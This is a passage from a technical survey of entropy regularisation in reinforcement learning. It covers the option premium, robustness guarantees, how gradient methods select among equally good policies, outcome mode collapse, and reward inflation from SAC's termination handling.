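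Ordinary reward maximisation is consistent with Value IIA when no actions tie. Pitis's axioms still exclude reward maximisation because they require a better action to have a strictly higher probability than a worse one, and a reward maximiser gives zero probability to every action except the best. A designer who wants the agent to take only the best action has no obvious reason to accept this requirement. Pitis describes the choice between the ordinary and soft Bellman equations as a design decision about "whether the agent values its own ability to choose".

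IIA for the policy has the well-known weakness of treating near-duplicates as separate alternatives, which is why the ten paraphrases in the previous section crowded out the one distinct response. Pitis also cites 2023 work by Xu and colleagues in which reward models that assumed IIA misranked responses when one category had many near-duplicates.

When the actions really are distinct, IIA is useful because it lets a designer add or remove actions without changing the agent's relative preferences among the rest.

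### The option premium

Pitis calls the entropy bonus an *option premium*, the extra value of choosing for oneself instead of having an outcome imposed. He argues that choice is valuable because an agent that chooses for itself can still change course, whereas an agent facing a lottery cannot. He cites the economist David Kreps, who analysed "preference for flexibility" in 1979. Someone who doesn't yet know whether they will want fish or meat has reason to book a restaurant that serves both, because they will know more by the time they order.

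Economists can measure this kind of benefit with logit models. In Daniel McFadden's models, each option has a value that the researcher can observe and a random part that only the person choosing can see. The person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of scale τ, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann probabilities, and the expected value of the highest total is the log-sum-exp, up to a constant. John Yellott showed in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent noise from the same distribution on each, the choices satisfy IIA only if the noise is Gumbel.

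John Rust applied the idea to decisions over time in a 1987 study of when Harold Zurcher replaced bus engines. This led him to the soft Bellman equation decades before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it.

In these models, the entropy bonus is a real gain. Suppose a person enters the room with four options worth 0.5 each, sees a fresh random amount added to each option and picks the largest total. If the random amounts average zero, the person receives 0.5 + τ ln 4 on average. A trained robot in the same room sees no such amounts, so it draws an action from fixed probabilities and earns 0.5. The entropy bonus therefore includes a benefit from information that the robot never receives.

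The option premium makes more sense for an agent that keeps learning, or that will notice something missing from the designer's description of the state. Pitis gives the example of an agent that adapts its behaviour to its current estimates. Even then, the size of the bonus depends on how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions, and nothing links this to how much the agent will learn.

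In 2015 Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki studied another economic model, in which people deliberately randomise, choosing probabilities to maximise expected value plus a term that favours spreading them out. They assumed that there is such an additive term and showed that under IIA it must be entropy. Pitis derives the term without assuming this form, but acknowledges that his axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable". He suggests that errors in value estimates might be a reason, since repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates may produce roughly Gumbel-distributed errors. Nobody has yet turned this into an exact argument for decisions over time.

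### Protection against wrong rewards

The robustness argument does not assume that choice is valuable in itself. Eysenbach and Levine showed in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) that training with an entropy reward solves certain problems in which the reward function varies, and they extended the analysis to changes in the environment in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). For varying rewards, they imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then replaces the reward function with the worst one from a permitted set. For every policy, the entropy-regularised return equals the ordinary return under that worst reward function.

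With one state, the proof takes a few lines. Let the adversary lower the reward of action *a* from r_a to r_a − c_a, where a negative c_a means an increase. The permitted changes satisfy

$$\sum_a \exp(c_a/\tau) \le 1$$

Write w_a for exp(c_a/τ). The agent's expected reward after the change is

$$\sum_a \pi_a r_a - \tau \sum_a \pi_a \ln w_a$$

The adversary minimises this. Since the w_a are positive and add up to at most 1, the second sum is largest when w_a = π_a, by the same argument that shows a KL divergence is non-negative. Substituting π_a for w_a gives the expected reward plus τ times the policy's entropy. Eysenbach and Levine prove the general case using convex duality.

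One of their examples has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. At τ = 1, the Boltzmann policy chooses the first action 73% of the time and the second 27%. The adversary's most damaging reply sets both rewards to 2.31, so the agent can't do better by favouring either action. An agent that always took the first action would be guaranteed only 2, and one that chose evenly would be guaranteed 2.19.

But both rewards have gone up. No w_a can exceed 1, so with discrete actions every reward in the permitted set is at least as high as the original. If there are two or more actions, the original reward function isn't in the set at all. Eysenbach and Levine say plainly that the method is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". One can give the adversary a budget ε by replacing the 1 in the constraint with exp(ε/τ), which allows some rewards to fall. This subtracts ε from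 the worst case of every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. (The paper states its equality for a positive ε, but in this derivation the equality is exact only at zero.)

The guarantee therefore gives little support to the preference for the room with four actions. At τ = 0.5, the room's soft value of 1.19 is the worst case over reward functions in which the adversary has had to raise the rewards, for instance by increasing all four from 0.5 to 1.19. Under the designer's original rewards, the agent earns 0.5 there.

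A KL penalty with a uniform reference gives a more useful guarantee. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) analyses this case, in which the average of exp(c_a/τ), instead of the sum, must be at most 1, so the original reward function is now in the set. The worst change lowers the reward of action *a* by τ ln(π_a/π_ref,a), which means the adversary lowers the rewards of actions that the policy favours and raises the others. In the paper's example of a grid containing water, the policy has to hedge against both lower rewards for its usual moves and higher rewards for moving towards the water.

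In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, the adversary now sets both to 1.62. The Boltzmann policy earns at least 1.62 under every permitted reward function, while always choosing the first action guarantees only 1.31. If the original rewards were right, the Boltzmann policy earns 1.73 instead of the 2 from always choosing the first action. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the designer thinks errors in the reward function are.

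Since this penalty doesn't favour the room with four actions, the argument can justify acting somewhat randomly in a given state without justifying a preference for states where the agent can act more randomly.

Raising the temperature τ shrinks the set of permitted reward functions when the constraint uses the sum, a result that Eysenbach and Levine call "somewhat surprising". When the constraint uses the average, raising τ enlarges the set, as one would expect if it gives stronger protection against changes in the reward.

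Eysenbach and Levine tested robustness to changes in the reward on four simulated control tasks. Agents trained with and without entropy both earned high ordinary reward, but only the entropy-trained agent did well under the worst-case reward. The paper computes that reward as r − ln π, which averages to the task reward plus the policy's entropy. The test therefore scored both agents on essentially the quantity that only the entropy-trained agent had learned to maximise. It confirms that the algorithm optimises its objective, but gives little evidence of how agents would handle the mistakes designers actually make.

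### Protection against changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem concerns changes in the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. It assumes positive rewards and an episode of T steps, and applies to an agent that trains at τ = 1 on a more pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(s,a) + H(s'|s,a)$$

The second term is the entropy of the next state. If J is the entropy-regularised return for this modified reward under the original dynamics, then T exp(J) is a lower bound on the return for the original reward under the worst permitted dynamics. A policy with a higher J therefore has a higher guaranteed return, though it may not have the best worst-case return.

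Most designers who use an entropy term train on r itself, so the guarantee they get is for a different reward function from the one they wrote. The modification also weights entropy heavily. In an episode of 100 steps, raising every reward tenfold adds only 2.3 to J, whereas choosing evenly among four actions can add as much as 139. The next-state entropy term also rewards the agent for seeking out unpredictable parts of the environment, which the usual entropy bonus doesn't. The designer can ignore this term if the environment is equally noisy everywhere, but otherwise has to estimate it.

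The theorem measures a change in dynamics using the old probability of each transition divided by the new one, so the adversary can make likely transitions somewhat less likely but can't rule them out, because that would make the measure infinite. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a new wall across a previously open route, or even some much milder changes. For example, if the next state has Gaussian noise and can lie anywhere on a line, the adversary can't shift its average without also increasing the noise.

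With discrete states and actions, the adversary's total budget is at least the policy's entropy summed over the episode, so a more random policy is robust to a larger set of changes. Eysenbach and Levine have not established how this set relates to the sets engineers normally use in robust control, and they warn that training with an entropy term may not protect against the changes in those sets.

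Their simulated tests gave better results than one would expect from the theorem alone. In one task, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers placed an obstacle in the way after training. The agent trained with almost no entropy always used the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle. The agent trained with more entropy had learned many routes and often got past it. In another task, a robot inserted a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the agent trained with more entropy succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

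Both the amount of entropy and where the agent acted randomly mattered. When the researchers knocked the puck aside after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the bigger displacements. In a navigation task, the entropy-trained policy was nearly deterministic beside costly areas and more random once it was past them. Adding the same noise everywhere to a standard policy helped it get round a new obstacle but sent it into the costly areas.

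These experiments show that variety in behaviour can help when the environment changes, but not that the variety has to come from an entropy reward. None of the comparisons included an entropy cost, which would also let randomness vary between states.

### Easier optimisation

Even if the designer wants the agent to maximise reward alone, an entropy term may help the algorithm find a policy that does so. In the grid experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a fading entropy term kept gradient ascent from settling on the smaller reward. To find out why, they examined the surface formed by plotting expected return against the policy's parameters.

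At a chosen point on this surface, they picked a random direction and measured how the return changed after a small step forwards and an equal step backwards. If the return falls both ways, the point is a peak along that direction. If it rises one way and falls by the same amount the other way, the point is on a slope. The difference between the two changes measures the slope, and their sum measures the curvature. Repeating this for many directions shows the shape of the surface around the point.

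Around the policy that went to the smaller reward, none of the sampled directions improved the return. A sharp valley of poor policies separated it from the policy that went to the larger reward. Adding entropy to the objective made many directions lead upwards. Making the policies more random opened a smooth path between the two solutions, which in some cases rose all the way.

The researchers then trained policies on three simulated walking robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They fixed the spread of the actions at different levels during training and evaluated each policy with its randomness switched off. On Hopper and Walker2d, the policies trained with more randomness learned faster and finished with 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained with a spread of 0.1. The best learning rate at a spread of 1 was ten times the best rate at 0.1. This may be because more randomness makes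 large steps safer, as the curvature measured during training on Hopper fluctuated much less when the policy was more random.

One poor Hopper policy shows how randomness can affect the final result. With no randomness, the reward curved downwards along about 85% of the sampled directions, as it would near a peak. With a spread of 1, almost all the measured curvature was indistinguishable from noise, and the reward rose steadily along a straight line in parameter space to a much better policy.

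On HalfCheetah, however, randomness barely affected the surface or the final reward, even though the task's mechanics are similar. Ahmed and colleagues say they would have drawn a different conclusion about entropy from Hopper and Walker2d alone. They had only five runs per setting, and random directions can miss the few that matter when a policy has many parameters. Their policies had hundreds of parameters, far fewer than most neural networks. Gradient ascent may also fail to find an upward path even where one exists.

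The robot experiments had no entropy term in the reward, because the researchers set the spread of the actions directly. The improvement came from acting randomly during training and remained when the researchers removed the randomness for evaluation. This result supports using entropy as a temporary aid, which an entropy cost can also provide. It gives no reason to make the agent value future entropy.

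Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a temporary entropy term also makes the final policy more robust. They used PPO to control two chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. These were the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from weather research, and the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable patterns such as flame fronts. They trained ten policies at each of five starting values of the entropy coefficient, including zero. The coefficient fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies had the same objective for the rest.

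The researchers trained each policy without noise in the agent's observations, then added noise at three intensities and measured how much the policy's cost increased relative to its cost without noise. For example, if a policy's cost rose from 100 to 120, its score was 0.2.

Some initial entropy made the policies more robust on both systems. On Lorenz, robustness kept increasing as the starting level of entropy rose. On Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, it increased up to an intermediate level and then fell, most clearly at the highest level tested. Since every policy finished training on the same objective, the early entropy must have affected which solution the algorithm reached.

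To look for signs of this in the networks, the researchers first multiplied together the matrix norms of each network's layers. This product limits how sharply the policy's average action can change when its observations change. The product fell as entropy increased on Lorenz, and fell then rose again on Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, matching the pattern for robustness. A network that reacts less sharply to its observations should also react less to noise in them, so this is a plausible explanation. But the study shows only a correlation, and it covers a single algorithm on two systems.

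Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues also measured the trace of the *Fisher information*, which captures how much the policy's action probabilities change when its parameters change slightly. Less robust policies tended to have more states where the trace was extremely high. They interpret this as support for a link between robustness and flat regions of the objective. But their policies were Gaussian, and the Fisher information of a Gaussian policy falls automatically when its variance rises, which weakens this evidence. If early entropy left some policies with a larger variance, the trace would be lower for those policies even if their networks were no smoother.

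## Which optimal policy gradient ascent selects

The course of training also determines which policy the agent learns when several earn the highest possible return, as with the robot's two doors. In small tasks, one can calculate exactly which policy this will be from the starting policy and the update rule.

### Two equally good actions

Suppose a task has one state and three actions, with rewards 1, 1 and 0. Any policy that never takes the third action earns 1, whether it always takes the first, always takes the second or mixes them.

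With one state, each step of the natural policy gradient multiplies every action's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After k steps from a uniform start, the probabilities are proportional to exp(ηk × reward). If two actions tie for the highest reward and a third earns 1 less, the probabilities are 42%, 42% and 16% when ηk is 1, and 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.3% when it is 5. As k grows, they approach an even split between the two best actions.

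These are also the Boltzmann probabilities at τ = 1/(ηk). An algorithm with no entropy term therefore passes through the policies that maximise the entropy-regularised return at lower and lower temperatures. If training stops when ηk is 5, the agent has the policy that would be optimal at τ = 0.2.

The even split depends on the uniform start. If the starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every step multiplies the first two by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 5:3 and training ends at 62.5% and 37.5%. Of all the optimal policies, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, at 0.223. The divergence is 0.255 for the even split and 0.693 for always taking the first action. The natural gradient keeps the policy close to its starting point, so it favours randomness only if the starting policy is random.

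### The path through the regularised optima

Müller and Cayci prove a general version of this result for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. They let the step size shrink to zero, so that training follows a continuous path, known as a gradient flow, and ηk becomes the training time t. To measure distance between policies in a task with many states, they use what they call the Kakade divergence:

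$$D_K(\pi, \pi_0) = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Here d^π(s) is the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s, so differences count for more in states that π visits often. Writing R for the return per step and π₀ for the starting policy, they show that at every time t the flow is at the policy that maximises

$$R(\pi) - \frac{1}{t}\, D_K(\pi, \pi_0)$$

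This is the return with a KL penalty of weight 1/t towards the starting policy, although the algorithm contains no such penalty.

The proof represents each policy by the share of time it spends on each state-action pair. In these coordinates the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its slope is the same everywhere. The Kakade divergence comes from a convex function φ, and the natural gradient flow changes the slope of φ at a constant rate equal to the rewards. After time t, that slope has changed by t times the rewards. Setting the slope of the penalised return to zero gives the same condition.

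The endpoint follows from comparing the flow at time t with any optimal policy π\*, whose return is R\*. Since π_t maximises the penalised return,

$$D_K(\pi_t, \pi_0) + t\,\big(R^* - R(\pi_t)\big) \le D_K(\pi^*, \pi_0)$$

The flow therefore never moves further from the starting policy than the nearest optimal policy is, and the lost return goes to zero as t grows, so the flow converges to the optimal policy closest to the start. This requires that the starting policy give every action a nonzero probability and that the agent visit every state whichever policy it follows.

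When a task involves several decisions, the "closest" optimal policy may not keep the starting ratio between tied actions. Suppose an agent can earn 1 immediately or enter a room with two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, with no discounting. Both routes are worth 1 to an agent that chooses correctly in the room. But if the agent starts with uniform probabilities, the room is at first worth only 0.5, so the direct route gains probability. This advantage shrinks as the agent learns to choose correctly, but the direct route still ends up twice as likely as the room, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the longer route needed five correct choices between two actions instead of one, the direct route would end up 32 times as likely. In a deterministic task without discounting, the natural gradient flow ends with the starting policy's probabilities for the best paths, rescaled to add up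 to 1, so routes that the untrained agent rarely completes remain rare even when they are just as good.

### How quickly the regularised optimum loses its error

Training time corresponds to 1/τ, so a theorem about the speed of the flow also bounds how much return the optimal policy loses at temperature τ. Müller and Cayci use this to derive the exponential fall mentioned earlier. The loss shrinks as exp(−Δ/τ), up to factors that are powers of 1/τ, and a matching lower bound shows that no larger exponent is possible.

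Δ is the least return an agent can lose by taking a suboptimal action once, in any state, and acting optimally afterwards. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, Δ is 1, and at τ = 0.1 the probability of the suboptimal action is only about 0.00002.

Δ is tiny when some action is almost as good as the best one. With rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0, Δ is 0.01, and at τ = 0.1 the agent still takes the second action almost as often as the first. Discounting also makes Δ tiny in tasks with distant goals. If a reward of 1 lies 100 steps away and γ is 0.9, wasting one step lowers the return by less than three millionths, and the exponential rate only helps once τ is smaller than that. The agent loses little return by wasting a step at that distance, but at ordinary temperatures it can't distinguish good actions from slightly worse ones.

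The upper bound also contains a power of 1/τ, whose exponent can be as large as ln|A|/(1 − γ), or 139 for four actions and γ = 0.99. Even if Δ is 0.1, the exponential outweighs this factor only when τ is below about 1/13,000. The theorem describes the limit correctly, but for a task like this it gives no useful estimate at the temperatures people normally use.

For natural gradient steps of fixed size, Müller and Cayci show that the lost return shrinks as exp(−Δηk), again up to powers of k. Their best guarantee for the version with an entropy term, with τ chosen to suit the number of steps, is exponential only in the square root of ηk. So when the gradient is exact, these guarantees give no reason to add entropy to speed up convergence to the best return. The theorem for fixed steps covers only the return. They identify the limiting policy only for the continuous flow, although the fixed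 steps and the flow coincide in a task with one state.

### Learning from samples without an entropy term

A real agent has to estimate the value of each action from experience, so its estimates will be poor for actions it stops trying. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) analyses an actor-critic method with no entropy term and no added exploration. The method learns from one unbroken stream of experience, so the agent can't escape a bad situation by starting a new episode.

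Their comparison policy chooses evenly among the best actions in every state. They prove that, with high probability, the KL divergence of this policy from the agent's policy never exceeds

$$\ln|A| + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

at any point in training. If the agent gave up one of the best actions completely, the divergence would be infinite, so the bound rules this out.

The argument begins with a standard inequality for *mirror descent*, a family of methods that improve a policy while penalising movement away from the current one. In a tabular task, where each state has its own parameters, the actor's update is the same as the natural gradient. The inequality bounds the sum of the divergence from the comparison policy and the total return lost so far by the initial divergence plus the critic's errors. Researchers usually discard the divergence and keep the lost return, but Hu and colleagues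 use the divergence to show that the agent continues to visit every state often enough for the critic to stay accurate. An accurate critic then keeps the divergence small at the next update, and the argument repeats.

The assumptions are strong. There are finitely many states and actions, the policy is a softmax of linear functions of the state's features, and the expected rewards and next states are also linear in those features. At least one optimal policy must be able to get from any state to any other, and training must start from a uniform policy.

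The bound is also very loose. With four actions and γ = 0.9, it is about 101. In a task with a single state and two tied actions, a divergence of that size would allow the probability of one action to fall below 10^−88. Hu and colleagues call this kind of result a weak implicit bias because it limits the policy's distance from the most random optimum without showing that the policy converges there. (Müller and Cayci describe the bound as growing with the number of iterations, but the symbol they read as iterations is the number of actions.) The same mirror descent inequality holds when the policy is compared with any other optimal policy, so it doesn't distinguish the most random one.

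Small reductions in probability can still matter in long tasks. Hu and colleagues give the example of a combination lock, where the agent earns a reward only after an exact sequence of actions. If a policy takes each of 20 correct actions with probability 95%, it opens the lock 36% of the time. A policy that is half as likely to take each action may be within the permitted distance, yet it opens the lock about once in three million attempts. Their guarantee of coming within 0.1 of the best value requires on the order of 10^16 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. They conclude that an agent can manage without explicit exploration in this setting, but leave open the question of when it should do so.

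### Fading the entropy term out

An entropy term that fades to zero during training can determine more firmly which optimal policy is selected. Yan Li, Guanghui Lan and Tuo Zhao studied a form of mirror descent with such a term. According to Müller and Cayci, the three proved that, for several schedules of temperatures and step sizes, the policy converges to the optimal policy with maximum entropy. The final policy therefore reflects the preference for entropy that the designer built into the algorithm, even though the entropy term has vanished.

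*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem that needs a rule for choosing among optimal policies. An outer program adjusts the reward function, an agent learns an optimal policy for that reward, and the outer program scores the policy. If several policies are optimal for the agent but get different scores, the reward function has no definite score until a rule selects one of them.

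They prove that as τ falls to zero, the regularised optimum approaches the optimal policy with the highest entropy, weighting each state's entropy by how often the policy visits it. This policy is unique if episodes can begin in any state and every policy keeps returning to all of them. It need not choose evenly among the optimal actions in each state. As in the earlier example with equal routes, the attraction towards states with many good actions remains in the limit, but it only decides between options with equal return.

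Zeng and colleagues also give an actor-critic algorithm that gradually removes the entropy term while the reward is still changing, and prove that it converges to a stationary point of the original problem, where the gradient of the outer objective is zero. In their guarantees, the number of samples needed for error ε grows as ε^−10, compared with ε^−3 when the temperature stays fixed and entropy continues to influence the solution.

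### Ordinary policy gradient favours the leader

The natural gradient kept the 5:3 ratio between the tied actions because it multiplied both by the same factor. Ordinary policy gradient with a softmax policy behaves differently. Each action has a parameter θ, its probability is proportional to exp(θ), and each step changes θ by

$$\eta \times \text{probability} \times \text{advantage}$$

where the advantage is the action's reward minus the policy's average reward. An action that the agent takes more often receives a larger update, even if it is no better.

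If the three actions start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average reward is 0.8, so each of the two good actions has an advantage of 0.2. Their parameters change at rates of 0.1 and 0.06, while the bad action's changes at −0.16. The first action therefore becomes increasingly more likely than the second, although both earn the same reward. With small steps, the probabilities of the three actions change as follows.

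| Training time ηk | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 10 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0.001% | 65%, 29%, 6% |
| 100 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 81%, 18%, 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 92%, 8%, 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 97%, 3%, 0.005% |

If training continued forever, the ordinary gradient would give the first action all the probability. While the two tied actions improve, their parameters θ₁ and θ₂ change in the ratio exp(θ₁) to exp(θ₂), so exp(−θ₂) − exp(−θ₁) stays constant. Each θ starts at the logarithm of its action's probability, which makes this difference 4/3. For the bad action's probability to vanish, its parameter has to fall without limit. The sum of the three parameters is constant, so at least one good action's parameter has to rise without limit. Only θ₁ can, because the constant difference keeps θ₂ below ln(3/4).

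The second action disappears slowly. Both tied actions benefit only while the bad action still has some probability, and that probability shrinks roughly as 1/(2ηk). The ratio between the first and second actions therefore grows in proportion to the square root of training time. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) studies the case of many states, each with one best action. The update has the same form, with an extra weight for each state, and the paper calculates the limit of the product of training time and each bad action's probability. Under the natural gradient this product would go to zero, because the bad actions' probabilities fall exponentially.

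From an exactly uniform start, the ordinary gradient also ends in an even split between the tied actions, but any small difference between them would grow. With an entropy term at a fixed temperature, both rules have the same unique optimum.

The effect also occurs when two actions are nearly tied. If the first action earns 0.99 and the second earns 1, the ordinary gradient from the same start increases the first action's lead at a rate of 0.036. Once the probabilities reach 90% and 10%, with almost nothing on the third action, the lead shrinks at a rate of only 0.0018. Training can therefore stop long before the better action catches up.

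### Collapse onto a few outcomes

In many applications the designer wants a range of good results. Someone searching for a drug would rather have a hundred promising molecules than one molecule a hundred times. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual objective works against this. They treat the final outcome of an episode as a single choice made by a softmax policy, and derive how the probabilities p of any two outcomes change under ordinary gradient flow:

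$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where a is the advantage. For tied outcomes this is the mechanism in the table above, with the more common outcome gaining whenever their shared advantage is positive.

Sinha and colleagues' equation establishes the important point that ordinary gradient ascent amplifies an early lead, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that collapse is inevitable and exponentially fast, whatever the optimisation algorithm or entropy term. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the exact gradient leaves the policy unchanged. If two tied outcomes compete with a worse one, their advantage shrinks as they become more probable, and the ratio between their probabilities grows as the square root of time. The natural gradient maximises the same expected return but preserves the ratio between tied outcomes. An entropy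 term changes the objective, and in this one-choice model the new optimum gives tied outcomes equal probability.

Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, treating that probability as a fixed number when calculating the gradient. The common outcome then gets a smaller reward each time it occurs, which cancels the advantage of occurring more often. Each parameter changes at the rate

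$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

so the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. From 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with rewards 1, 1 and 0, the first action's parameter initially stays still, the second's rises at 0.4 and the third's falls at 0.4. The policy ends with an even split.

Besides breaking ties, this can also reduce return. With rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy settles on probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and earns an average of 0.83 out of a possible 1. Adding 1 to every reward in the three-action example would change the result to 40%, 40% and 20%. The update is the gradient of the sum of each reward times the log-probability of its outcome, so it fits the policy to a target distribution instead of maximising return. When the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, the target is an even spread over the valid answers, and the policy loses no return by matching it.

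To test the remedy, the researchers added it to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They estimated each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. In one small grid, two outcomes earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. With plain GRPO, even with an entropy term, nearly every attempt reached the first outcome by the end of training, although the policy had found both early on. With the scaling, both outcomes remained about equally common, but the policy still settled on a few paths to each.

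If every path had been equally likely at the start, an exact natural gradient would have kept the outcomes at 35:7, or 83% and 17%. Near-total collapse is closer to what the ordinary gradient produces, but GRPO also uses sampled groups and rescaled advantages. Chance differences between groups can also push the probabilities of tied outcomes apart, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

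Another test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers, all of which the researchers can list. Gemma-3 4B Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, had to propose causal graphs that fit some data, block structures that match a view from above, or logical expressions that fit a set of observations. The table shows the share of valid answers found by sampling from each trained model, averaged over five runs. FlowRL is an earlier method that is also designed to match outcome probabilities to rewards.

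| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Block structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These gains are large, but the puzzles are small, with four-node graphs and two-variable expressions. On causal graphs, Sinha and colleagues tried five group sizes and three lower limits on the estimated probability, and the share of answers found ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the settings. The figure in the table comes from the best combination. With groups of four, the scaled method did barely better than plain GRPO's reported 16%, perhaps because four samples give a poor estimate of how common an outcome is.

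In a drug-design test, the scaled method found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, and the established REINVENT method found 5,695. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418. When the chemistry was restricted to one family of reactions, the scaled method found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found about one. But the scaled method also replaced REINVENT's learning rule with GRPO, and there was no run with plain GRPO, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. If nearly all the molecules in a batch are different, they all have the same estimated frequency, and the scaling hardly changes their relative rewards.

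Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes. That problem would be worse for free-form text, where two answers rarely match word for word. The researchers also say their method doesn't apply directly to algorithms with a learned critic, such as PPO.

### From tables to deep networks

The exact results above assume either that every action in every state has its own parameter or that the policy is linear in fixed features. Deep networks share parameters across states, most deep reinforcement learning uses optimisers that rescale the gradient for each parameter, and clipping changes the updates further, so neither rule in the table describes such training exactly.

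Even in the three-action task, how the policy is parameterised can change which action the ordinary gradient selects. Suppose the second action's θ is twice an adjustable weight, while the other two θs are adjusted directly. The slope with respect to that weight is twice as large, and each change in the weight moves θ twice as far, so θ changes four times as fast. At the starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second action's θ now rises at 0.24 and the first's at 0.1. The second action overtakes the first and eventually gets all the probability, although the rewards, the starting policy and the set of possible policies are the same. The natural gradient flow would still end at 5:3, because it measures change in the probabilities themselves.

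Research on supervised learning has found a similar dependence. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) summarises results for classifying data that a straight boundary can separate. In the cases that earlier researchers analysed, gradient descent on logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. Using another optimisation method, or arranging the same linear network differently, can lead to a different boundary. For deep networks, the results require explicit assumptions about the network's structure and the course of training.

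Theories of language-model training have similar limits. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that gradient ascent converges on a regularised objective, but only for softmax policies that are linear in fixed features of each response. Even in this case the objective is not concave overall, so following the gradient upward might not lead to the best policy. The curvature can also become more extreme as the reference policy's smallest response probability falls, and a language model gives most possible responses a tiny probability. The proof therefore has to show that training stays where the objective is well behaved, and it uses the exact gradient of a softmax-linear policy to do so.

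Müller and Cayci also extend their analysis to other regularisers, each with its own version of the natural gradient. If the regulariser uses the sum of log-probabilities instead of entropy, the starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 lead to 65% and 35%, rather than 62.5% and 37.5%. A designer who knows only that a network was trained by "policy gradient" therefore can't predict which of several equally good behaviours it has learned. To find out, the designer would have to train the same network from the same starting policy under different update rules and count how often each good outcome occurs.

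## Experiments on delayed termination

If an agent's actions determine when a task ends, an entropy reward changes how much the agent gains or loses by ending it. In neural networks, this effect is easier to observe than a preference among equally good policies, because researchers can see whether the agent finishes the task and how long it takes. The main experiments date from 2022, and later work has tested the same change to the algorithm in other settings.

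### Entropy before and after the end

SAC's critic target is the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, with a marker d for the end of an episode:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

When the episode ends, d changes from 0 to 1, which removes V(s′) and the entropy it includes. The agent therefore collects τ times its entropy at every step before the end and nothing afterwards. Yu and colleagues call this side effect *reward inflation*.

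Suppose τ is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the agent chooses uniformly from an interval of length 2 at every step. Its entropy is 0.69, so each step earns a bonus of 0.069, and continuing forever is worth 6.9. Finishing now is better only if the reward for it exceeds 6.9. If the interval has length 0.5 instead, the entropy is −0.69 and continuing forever is worth −6.9. The agent then does better by ending the episode at once, even with a penalty of 5.

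With continuous actions, the effect can reverse during training. A new policy is usually spread widely, so its entropy is often positive and each further step earns a bonus. Once the entropy reaches SAC's usual target, which is negative, each further step is penalised instead. By then τ has usually fallen a long way, so the late penalty is much smaller than the early bonus.

### SimpleChain

Yu and colleagues built a small task, SimpleChain, to isolate the effect. It has five nodes in a row, and the agent starts at the left end. The agent receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes with no further reward. The action is a number between −1 and 1. The agent moves right if the number is at least 0.8 and left otherwise, so a uniform policy moves right only one time in ten. An attempt succeeds if the agent reaches the right end within 50 steps.

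At τ = 0.2, a uniform policy receives an entropy reward of about 0.14 per step, which turns the step penalty of 0.05 into a net gain of about 0.09. With γ = 0.99, wandering forever gives a discounted return of almost 9, whereas going straight to the end loses up to 0.20 in task reward. The direct route also requires the agent to keep its actions between 0.8 and 1, where the entropy is at most ln 0.2, or −1.61, which adds a penalty of at least 0.32 per step.

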